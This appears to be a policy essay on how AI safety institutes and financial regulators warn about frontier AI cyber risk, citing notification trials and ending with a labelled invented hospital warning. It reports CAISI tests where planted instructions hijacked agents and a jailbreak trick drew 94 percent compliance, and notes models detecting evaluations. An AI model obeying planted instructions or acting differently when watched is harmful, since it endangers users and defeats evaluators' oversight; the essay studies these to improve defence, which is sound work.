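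The clearest response from a financial regulator came from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises the country's banks. It published a bulletin in April and last updated it in July, according to Wealth Professional. The bulletin names Claude Mythos Preview and connects the danger to three existing guidelines, on technology risk, operational resilience and outside suppliers. Banks already have to answer to examiners under those guidelines, which gives them more reason to act than a blog post alone would. But Anthropic had also published its own account of the model in April, so the regulator was responding to Mythos but not necessarily to AISI's test of it.

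There is less evidence about the banks themselves. Nobody appears to have published figures showing whether they now patch faster or how many old systems they have disconnected since April.

Software makers issued patches at record rates after the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned about frontier AI in June, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). The warning may have contributed, but AI tools also help software makers find flaws in their own products, which gives them more to patch with or without a warning.

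Issuing more software patches does not always make customers safer, because attackers can study each published patch to learn what it fixes and then target customers who have not installed it. Suppose software makers go from issuing 1,000 patches a month to 1,500, and an organization still installs 60 percent of them within a week. It now installs 900 in that time instead of 600, but the number still missing after a week rises from 400 to 600.

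In September the spring warnings could have looked like a false alarm, because there was still no comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen such a rise since September. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, so the basic measures advised in April would have protected many victims. This partly supports the advice, but it also suggests that many organizations had not followed it. In *Cyber chief*, a news release from the same month, the NCSC blamed years of "tech on the cheap". Companies that save money on security, like banks that hold too little capital, do not bear all the resulting harm, which can also affect their customers' data or a hospital's supplies.

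### The letter to the G20

Bailey also raised the danger with finance ministers as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the financial system and coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. He wrote to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of large economies, before their meeting in North Carolina on August 31 and September 1, 2026. His most prominent new concern was frontier AI, though the letter also covered government debt, private credit and the AI investment boom.

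Bailey wrote that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks, and that the financial system's dependence on a few technology suppliers made this worse. To see why, suppose 20 banks run separate systems, each with a 5 percent chance of a serious outage in a given year. On average one bank a year is hit, and customers can use the others. If all 20 rely on one supplier with the same 5 percent chance, the average is still one bank a year, but all 20 stop together about once every 20 years.

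Losing financial records could do more harm than a service outage. The Record describes a scenario from the British government's risk register in which attackers overwrite data central to the financial system and restoring it takes years. Depositors who could not trust their balances might start a run even on a sound bank.

The letter had two sets of addressees:

| Addressee | What Bailey asked for |
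|---|---|
| Governments | Make the safe and responsible release and deployment of models a priority, on a global basis |
| Financial firms | Manage software weaknesses better, and be able to rebuild critical systems and data from bare hardware |
| Financial firms and technology suppliers | Prepare for disruption that hits several firms or a shared supplier at once |

The requests to firms, summarized on the law firm blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026), are concrete enough for a supervisor to check. A bank can test whether it can rebuild its payment system from empty machines, for example. The request to governments is vaguer. Bailey wrote that many jurisdictions lack "the protocols" to manage the development and release of advanced models, but the FSB (2026) press release names no jurisdiction, sets no deadline and does not describe what a good protocol would contain. A finance minister may also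 be the wrong person to ask, since in many countries another ministry is responsible for AI.

*New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (Vasques, 2026) quotes the passage on release and deployment at length. Other reporters focused on Bailey's phrase "most immediate concern". In the press release, the phrase follows a sentence about frontier AI models, so it most naturally means that cyber risk is the most immediate danger those models pose. Seers, for Reuters, described cyber risk as the most immediate concern for the global financial system. *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system* (Stanciuc, 2026) went further and ranked it above every other threat to stability. Bailey had not ranked the dangers that way, and had devoted much of the letter to debt and share prices.

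The letter shows that a senior official had taken up AISI's subject within five months, but not that AISI's work was the reason. Bailey referred only to "recent developments", which could mean AISI's tests, the Hugging Face incident, the restricted release of Mythos or all of them.

*FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reports that in October the FSB sent the G20 its final list of sound practices for adopting AI. The American presidency of the G20 had requested the work, and the FSB had already held a public consultation on it, so this was not a response to the August letter either. The practices also concern how financial firms use AI, whereas Bailey had asked governments about how developers release it. No government is on record as changing its release rules because of the letter, though three months is a short time for that.

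### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI's best-known warning was about models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. CAISI could test them without anyone's permission because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, which anyone can download and run. At the end of September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model was ahead on almost all of them, and CAISI found an American model that performed about as well as DeepSeek's best at a lower average cost.

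CAISI also tested the security of agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as handling email, by planting malicious instructions in the material they processed. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on American frontier models. When the testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

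A company choosing a model needs the underlying rates as well as the ratio between them. An agent that obeys planted instructions 12 percent of the time does so 12 times as often as one that obeys them 1 percent of the time. The ratio is the same for agents with rates of 60 and 5 percent, but neither of those agents is safe to leave alone with a company's email.

CAISI wrote that growing use of the models could endanger software developers, consumers and national security, but it did not ask developers or consumers to take any specific step. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went further, presenting the findings as proof of American dominance and calling it dangerous and shortsighted to rely on foreign AI. Reporters could then write about a security flaw or a race between countries. No one seems to have counted which story got more coverage.

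It also affected the warning's credibility. The Commerce Department exists partly to promote American business, and one of its own centers was criticizing a foreign competitor. A software developer in Kenya or Indonesia who reads only the announcement has good reason to suspect a sales pitch, even though the measurements may be entirely correct and others can repeat them because the weights are public.

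Use of Chinese models was rising quickly around this time. In a study of OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 1 percent of weekly use in late 2024 and nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek was two to four times as widely used in Africa as in other regions, and linked this to the models being free and easy to obtain. Microsoft sells competing services, so it too has an interest in the subject.

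These figures do not show that people ignored CAISI. Most of the OpenRouter data predate the evaluation, and Microsoft's estimate is a single snapshot, so it cannot show whether use changed. Even a later rise in use would be weak evidence, because use might have grown faster without the warning.

Government bans on DeepSeek don't show that CAISI's evaluation had an effect either. Italy blocked the app in January 2025, and Australia and Taiwan had barred it from government devices by early February, mainly over data protection and national security. These bans came more than half a year before CAISI published its evaluation, so they cannot have resulted from it, though they may have helped prompt it.

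A fairer test would follow companies that built products on DeepSeek's models before the evaluation. The warning probably mattered if more of them switched models, or added protection against planted instructions, than similar companies using another Chinese model that CAISI had not tested. The comparison would have to end once CAISI tested that model too. CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American models.

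CAISI's warning may also encourage some readers to use the model, because one that complies with 94 percent of malicious requests is attractive to criminals, even though it is a poor choice for a bank. In November 2026 the NCSC attributed attackers' lower costs partly to "cheap, capable open models". It did not name DeepSeek, and criminals could find such models without an American government report. Still, warning legitimate users does not stop people who want the model for its faults, and nobody can recall weights that are already on thousands of computers.

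### A scientific report without recommendations

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired the latest International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of its advisory panel, and AISI provides the secretariat. The report is meant for policymakers, but the experts deliberately recommend no policies. Their task is to describe the evidence, so there is no advice for governments to follow or refuse.

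That restraint makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support the same text, though *TIME* reported that the United States declined to back the 2026 edition. Coverage of that kind is about diplomacy rather than risk.

The experts wrote that models had become better at distinguishing a test from real use, which makes the institutes' own testing before release less reliable. A reassuring result is weaker evidence if the model may have behaved well only because it detected the test. AISI's cyber results are less affected because they are alarming. A model that breaks into a network during a test is able to do so, whether or not it detected the test.

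Officials have praised the report. In a session summarized in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, Eileen Donahoe, a former American diplomat, cited it as a way for countries that do not build frontier models to contribute to AI safety. Such praise shows that people know about the report, but not that any government has acted on it.

The first edition, from January 2025, has the clearest link to a law. A group of experts appointed by California's governor cited that edition in a June 2025 report on frontier AI policy. The legislature then referred to the group's work in the findings of a law signed in September 2025, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. These references show that the drafters had access to the evidence, but California might have passed the same law without it, since the state had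 already debated a stricter bill in 2024, before the first edition came out.

A researcher could answer the same question more directly for the 2026 edition by comparing drafts of a rule from before and after February 2026, noting which provisions changed, and asking the officials who changed them what they had been reading. Nobody appears to have done this yet.

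## Designing a warning about frontier AI risk

An AI safety institute can rarely force anyone to act on a warning, but it can choose whom to warn, what to ask for and how to check the response. The financial cases help with these choices, and so does computer security, where warnings are frequent and outsiders can often see whether the recipient has fixed the problem.

### A catalog of flaws with repair deadlines

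In November 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which is separate from CAISI) started a public catalog of software flaws that attackers were already using. The directive that established the catalog, *BOD 22-01*, required federal agencies to fix the listed flaws. Companies, hospitals and local governments can read the catalog but have no duty to act on it.

Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley explain in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* that CISA lists a flaw only if it has an identification number, there is credible evidence of attacks, and a patch or other remedy exists. The last condition means every entry comes with something the reader can do.

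Organizations repair the software flaws listed in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog faster than other flaws. Edwards (2024), in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, used the security company Bitsight's scans of internet-facing systems at more than a million organizations. Half of the listed flaws were gone after 174 days, compared with 621 days for other flaws. But nearly 60 percent of the listed flaws were critical, compared with 30 percent of the rest. Organizations fixed listed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast as other critical flaws, but there was almost no difference among medium-severity flaws. Even comparing flaws of the same severity may overstate the catalog's effect, because a flaw under attack also attracts news coverage and alerts from the software's maker. CISA's figures show a smaller gap, with listed flaws fixed nine days sooner on average, or 36 days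 sooner on internet-facing systems.

The duty to repair seems to matter too. Federal agencies fixed a 63 percent larger share of listed flaws by the deadline than other organizations did, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws due within a week, agencies met the deadline 54 percent of the time and other organizations 34 percent. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for being late. They also had a dashboard showing their unrepaired flaws, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference came from the duty and how much from the dashboard.

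Goldstein and colleagues report that the share of listed flaws left exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72 percent at federal agencies and by 31 percent at local governments and infrastructure operators that had signed up for CISA's scans. They don't give the starting levels, so the agencies may not have ended with a smaller share. If the share started at 50 percent for the agencies and 20 percent for the others, both groups would have ended at about 14 percent.

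More recent results are worse. CyberScoop reports that the more than 13,000 organizations in a Verizon study fully repaired only 26 percent of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 to 43 days, and the number of listed flaws facing a typical organization jumped. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws. Organizations may give each entry less attention as the list grows, though a longer list also means more work.

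CISA (2026) replaced the old deadlines in June, partly because AI may shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks. The new directive speeds up the most urgent repairs and lets agencies defer less risky ones. Its deadlines depend on whether a system is exposed to the internet, whether CISA lists the flaw, whether attackers can automate the attack and how much control it gives them. Satter (2026) reports in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* that agencies have three days to fix, disable or disconnect the system in the most serious cases. The law firm Wiley notes in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that agencies have until December 7, 2026, to adopt the new timelines, so it is too early to judge the results.

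### Whom to address and what to ask

The best recipient for a warning is someone who can carry out the request and considers it their job. *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a study based on interviews with 24 web hosting companies, found that most were reachable and were used to handling reports of security flaws. They often did nothing because the faulty code belonged to their customers and nobody was paying them to repair it, a problem that a more persuasive message would not have solved.

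An AI institute faces the same division of responsibility. A developer can strengthen a model's safeguards but can't disconnect a hospital's old server, and the hospital can't change the model. The institute should therefore send each a separate request. Otherwise, requests can reach people who can't act on them. Many of the finance ministers who received Bailey's letter to the G20, for example, have no power to fulfill its request about releasing models.

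Intermediaries can help if the task falls within their mandate. In *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024), researchers told 168 national cyber response teams about insecure settings in the internet's address system, and published statistics that let each team compare itself with the others. Over three campaigns, owners fixed 98 percent of the vulnerable domains and 54 percent of the vulnerable servers. The study had no unwarned group, so we don't know how many they would have fixed anyway. About 2 percent of the teams replied that the problem was outside their mandate, which is useful because the sender then knows to try someone else.

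A warning should ask for an action that the addressee can finish by the deadline and an outsider can check, such as disconnecting a server. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a recent order of this kind. On a Tuesday in October, CISA named the flaws and the agencies that had to address them, and set a deadline two days later. Under CISA's rule, an agency that cannot install a patch can instead comply by disabling the system or taking it offline.

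### What to say about the consequences

Two randomized trials in Germany tested what makes website operators act on a warning. In *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day*, Maass, Clement and Hollick (2021) warned some operators that their sites were leaking technical information. Within a month, 59 percent of those warned by letter had fixed the problem, compared with 40 percent of those warned by email and 4 percent of those who got no warning.

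Some messages also described how an attacker could exploit the leak. In emails this made little difference, but in letters it reduced the repair rate from 64 to 52 percent. Nearly all the decline came from one kind of file that is not directly harmful. One guess is that describing an attack looked exaggerated for these files. For the more serious leaks, repair rates rose when the message described an attack, but there were too few of those sites to draw a conclusion.

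Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020) got better results by citing consequences in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*. They wrote to the owners of 4,754 websites that used Google's visitor-tracking tool without a privacy setting that German authorities consider mandatory. They varied the sender, the medium and the reason given for acting.

| Message | Fixed about a month later |
|---|---|
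| No message | 7% |
| The setting harms visitors' privacy | 30% |
| The setting breaks data protection law | 43% |
| It breaks the law, and the law allows fines | 50% |

Visitors suffer the harm to privacy but the owner pays the fine, so the result fits the payday loan experiment, in which borrowers responded best to the cost they would bear themselves. It also suggests that an AI institute should mention any existing legal duty. Canada's banking regulator did this when it tied its bulletin on Mythos to guidelines that banks already had to follow.

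Neither trial measured the separate effect of telling owners what to do, because every message linked to a tool for checking the site, and the tool came with instructions. Owners wanted that help. In the 2020 trial, nearly half of them apparently used the tool, and 204 wrote or called to ask how to make the repair or whether it had worked. Maass and colleagues also cite several earlier studies in which fuller messages led to more repairs. Including instructions seems safe, but the size of their effect is uncertain.

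### Whether to name the model

An institute should name the model when the reader's decision depends on which model is affected. A company choosing between DeepSeek and a rival needs to know which one follows planted instructions. Stress tests also show that investors can use results for named institutions.

A hospital, on the other hand, has to patch the same server whichever model an attacker uses. Naming the model may mislead the hospital, because its staff might feel safe once the developer tightens that model's safeguards, even though the NCSC expects models that anyone can download to catch up within months. For such readers, the institute could describe what the model can do and name it only in the technical report.

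Deciding whether to name a risk is easier for CISA, because attackers are already exploiting the flaws in its catalog. Naming a flaw therefore informs defenders more than attackers. An AI institute often finds a dangerous ability before criminals have used it, and a headline naming the model would show them where to look. Naming is riskiest for downloadable models, which nobody can recall. If a model is behind a company's safeguards, the institute can wait to name it until those safeguards work.

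### How to state likelihood

Readers disagree widely about what words such as "likely" mean. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested this in 24 countries with sentences from the United Nations climate panel, which uses "very likely" for a chance of at least 90 percent. Readers took the panel's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside the words, readers' estimates came closer to the intended meaning and they distinguished the terms better. The study did not measure behavior, but the misunderstanding could easily change a decision. If a precaution is worth taking only if the chance of a loss exceeds 70 percent, a manager who reads "likely" as 60 percent will refuse it, and one who reads it as 80 percent will approve it.

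An institute should therefore state a probability both in words and as a numerical range, and specify the event and the date by which it would happen. Readers can check a claim such as "a 60 to 80 percent chance that a freely downloadable model will complete our small-company test by June 30", but not the NCSC's "possible – perhaps likely" or Bailey's remark that there could be some correction at some point.

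The range will often be a judgment, and the institute should say so. Jansen notes that warnings about unlikely but severe events need especially careful drafting. He suggests that central banks tell the general public that instability is rare but very costly, so building resilience is worthwhile even in calm times. This approach would also suit a public summary about AI, as long as the experts' version contains the numbers.

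### When to lower an alarm

An institute that keeps adding warnings without ending any will end up like a financial stability report that expresses concern in every issue. It could avoid this by giving each warning a review date and stating in advance what would end it. CISA's new directive takes a similar approach to repairs, deferring less risky ones while speeding up urgent ones.

When an institute lowers or withdraws a warning, it should give the reason as well as the date. It might do so because hospitals have disconnected their exposed servers, because a developer has fixed the model, or because the original test was wrong. Only in the last case was the warning a mistake, but readers may count a successful warning as a false alarm if the institute doesn't explain. The institute should also check whether the danger could return. Austria's mortgage limits expired partly because they had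 worked, and a hospital that has been safe for a year may connect another old server.

### What to say privately first

An institute should usually warn the developer first, because the developer may be able to remove the danger before anyone else learns of it. It should also warn the makers of any vulnerable software early, so that a patch is ready when customers receive the warning. The ESRB gave the Dutch finance minister more than two months' notice of its recommendation. That is probably too long for a cyber danger, given how quickly downloadable models catch up with frontier ones.

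An institute that notifies a developer privately should set a fixed date for publishing the warning. Otherwise, the developer could postpone publication indefinitely by promising a fix. The institute might allow 30 days, for example, and publish at once if attacks begin. It should also write the public version before it tells anyone, in case the news leaks, as it did with Northern Rock's support.

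Some details should stay private even after the warning is published. Hospitals need to know which systems to disconnect, but not the instructions that led the model through the attack.

### Who follows up

The American guidance on leveraged lending had little measurable effect until supervisors clarified it and examiners began criticizing individual banks. An institute without supervisory powers needs a partner that has them, such as a hospital regulator, and the two should agree before publication on who will contact recipients that do not respond. If it has no such partner, the institute can at least ask recipients for a written answer, as the ESRB does when it tells governments to act or explain.

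Repeating a warning is a poor way to follow up. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) cites an earlier trial in which writing to direct contacts improved repairs, but repeating the notice did not. In the 2020 German trial, some recipients recognized the letterhead on later messages and stopped reading them closely. A telephone call from someone with authority over the hospital would be a different kind of follow-up, but neither trial tested one.

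### Where the comparison with finance fails

A handful of developers build the most capable models, hold much of the evidence about them and can often refuse to have them tested. The case for publishing results by name is therefore weaker than it is for banks, because a developer that gets bad publicity may stop giving the institute access. There are also too few developers to compare a warned group with an unwarned one, as researchers did with banks. Private contact with developers and a law that would make testing compulsory matter more for AI than for banking.

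There is no long record of AI disasters against which to check forecasts, so an institute can't yet know its false-alarm rate. This makes the advice to reduce false alarms harder to follow than it is for central banks, which have had few crises but enough for researchers to test whether gloomier reports preceded them. An institute could build a record by forecasting smaller events, such as when a model will pass a given test, but this would take patience because a few forecasts can't show whether its odds are right. Even if it correctly gives ten independent events a 20 percent chance each, there is about an 11 percent chance that none of them will happen.

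AI risk also has no market price comparable to the cost of insuring a bank's debt. An AI developer's share price mainly reflects expected profits and could rise if the developer discovered a powerful new ability. An institute therefore can't learn much from event studies about whether people believed its warning, and has to observe behavior directly. It also can't count on investors to discipline a careless developer as they might a weak bank.

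The last difference is that a warning about AI may draw attention to a dangerous ability. A central bank worries that depositors will panic, but an AI institute also has to worry that some readers will try to misuse the ability. This weakens the case for publishing as much detail as the European supervisors did in 2011. The case for being specific about the remedy remains strong, because a criminal learns very little from a request to disconnect old servers.

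The lessons about addressees, actions and follow-up are least affected by these differences, because they depend on whether a reader has the means and a reason to act, and in that respect a hospital manager is in much the same position as a banker.

### A warning to hospitals, before and after

The following warnings are invented, including the test results and the dates. The first is typical of a general alert:

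> Recent tests show that advanced AI models can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks. The threat is evolving rapidly. All organizations should review their defenses and remain vigilant.

A hospital manager could agree with every word and do nothing. Here is a version for hospital operators:

> **January 11, 2027. To chief executives and heads of IT at all hospitals**
>
> By Friday, January 29, find every remote-access system that can be reached from the internet, and either install all missing security updates or disconnect it. If disconnecting a system would endanger patients, limit access to approved staff devices and tell us when you will replace it. In our tests, an AI model broke into a simulated network with outdated remote-access systems in 7 of 10 attempts. Nobody was defending the network, so yours may be harder to attack. We think it likely (a 60 to 80 percent chance) that criminals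 will be able to use a model this capable by June 30. An intruder could lock your patient records and force you to cancel operations. By January 29, tell the hospital regulator how many systems you have found, updated and disconnected, and how many are still exposed. The regulator will call every hospital that has not replied by February 5, and will publish national totals on February 26. Instructions and a telephone helpline are on the regulator's website. We will renew, change or withdraw this warning by April 30.

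| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| Addressed to two named posts | The chief executive can approve the disruption, and the head of IT can do the work |
| Request comes first | The Bank of England's April 2007 report opened with reassurance, and readers could miss the danger |
| One task with a date | A hospital can finish it in under three weeks, and a scan can partly check it |
| Alternative for systems that must stay on | Otherwise a hospital with one essential old machine might ignore the whole request |
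| Test result with its main limitation | Reporters and managers are less likely to mistake a laboratory result for a forecast |
| Likelihood in words and numbers, with a date | Readers interpret "likely" differently |
| One sentence on consequences for the hospital | Personal costs can prompt action, but a long account of an attack may backfire |
| Model not named | The hospital's task is the same whichever model an attacker uses |
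| Reply, telephone call and published totals | A hospital can expect someone to notice if it does nothing |
| Helpline on the regulator's own website | In both German trials, some recipients doubted the message and looked for another way to verify it |
| Review date | The warning does not stay in force merely because nobody withdrew it |

The new version is about seven times as long, so the institute would need a one-line summary for the press. The new version also covers only one weakness. A hospital that meets the deadline could still be breached with a stolen password, so the institute should not present the published totals as a measure of overall safety.

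A similar American program suggests what response to expect. In 2023 CISA sent 1,754 notices about flaws used in ransomware attacks, 440 of them to healthcare organizations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over 850 Vulnerable Devices Secured Through CISA Ransomware Program*. Recipients across all sectors secured or disconnected 852 devices, about one for every two notices. There was no unwarned group for comparison, so we can't tell how many of those devices would have been secured or disconnected anyway.

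### Measuring the response

The institute should begin recording hospitals' behavior at least a month before the warning. Daily external scans would show how many exposed systems each hospital has and how quickly it normally repairs them. Without that baseline, the institute would mistake ordinary maintenance for an effect of the warning. In the 2020 German trial, 9 percent of website owners who received no message fixed their sites within about two months.

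The institute could send every hospital the same request and vary one element at random, such as the sentence about canceled operations. It would be wrong to leave some hospitals unwarned about a serious danger just to have a comparison. If the danger allows a short delay, the institute could also warn half of the hospitals a week before the rest and compare the two groups during that week. Hospitals under the same management should receive the same version, because they probably share an IT department. Maass and colleagues did this for websites with a common owner.

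The number of hospitals limits what such a trial can detect. Suppose 300 separately managed hospitals take part, and half receive each version. If 60 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other finish the task, the margin of error on that 10-point difference is about 11 points, so the institute could not be confident that the wording mattered. It would have to repeat the comparison in later warnings or test bigger changes.

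*Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (2021) explains that recipients may behave differently if they know they are being studied. University researchers have sometimes concealed their experiments for this reason, but a government body that did so could lose hospitals' trust. It could instead announce once that it regularly compares different wordings, without saying which hospital receives which.

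The published response rate must count every hospital that received the warning. If 240 of 300 hospitals reply and 180 of those have finished, the rate is 75 percent among hospitals that replied but only 60 percent among all hospitals. The gap was much wider in the 2021 trial, where Maass and colleagues found that 85 to 90 percent of recipients who had visibly read the message fixed the problem, compared with 49 percent of everyone they had notified. Replies alone are also not fully reliable. Of the 86 recipients who wrote that they had fixed the problem or passed it on to someone who would, three still had it at the end of the month.

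A final scan six months later would show whether the repairs lasted. In the 2020 trial, only 3.5 percent of the corrected sites had reverted after seven months.

There are too few AI developers for an experiment, so the institute would have to keep a record of individual cases. It could note the date and content of each private request, the developer's answer and the result of a repeat test, then publish the record once disclosure is safe. The record could show, for example, whether OpenAI changed any safeguard on the Astra models because of AISI's findings.

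### The neutral tester

An institute that campaigns for action may lose its standing as a neutral tester. Once it has told every hospital to act, it has a reason to prefer alarming results, because reassuring ones would undermine its campaign. Developers might then refuse access, and readers might discount the findings. The American evaluation of DeepSeek shows how an institute can lose its neutral standing even when its measurements are sound, since the Commerce Secretary presented the results as a national victory. The International AI Safety Report avoids this problem by making no recommendations, but it therefore gives readers no request to follow.

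The best reply is that one body can run the tests and another can ask people to act, as in December 2026, when AISI published the test results and the NCSC told organizations what to do about them. An institute can protect itself further by announcing its tests and thresholds in advance and publishing reassuring results as prominently as alarming ones. CISA's fixed conditions for listing a flaw similarly leave its staff less room to choose flaws that suit an argument. Asking a hospital to install updates is also a much smaller step than lobbying for a law or against a company.

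Separating the jobs may also make the request more persuasive. In the 2020 trial, 45 percent of owners fixed their sites after hearing from legal researchers, compared with 39 percent after hearing from computer scientists, although the computer scientists presumably knew more about websites. The problem was legal, so owners may have given more weight to a sender with authority on the law. A hospital might likewise take a request from its regulator more seriously than one from a laboratory that tests AI.

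The institute and its partner may both fail to make sure that the recipients act on the warning, as the Bank of England and the FSA did with Northern Rock. They should therefore put in writing who sends the request, who receives the replies and who calls the hospitals that do not answer.
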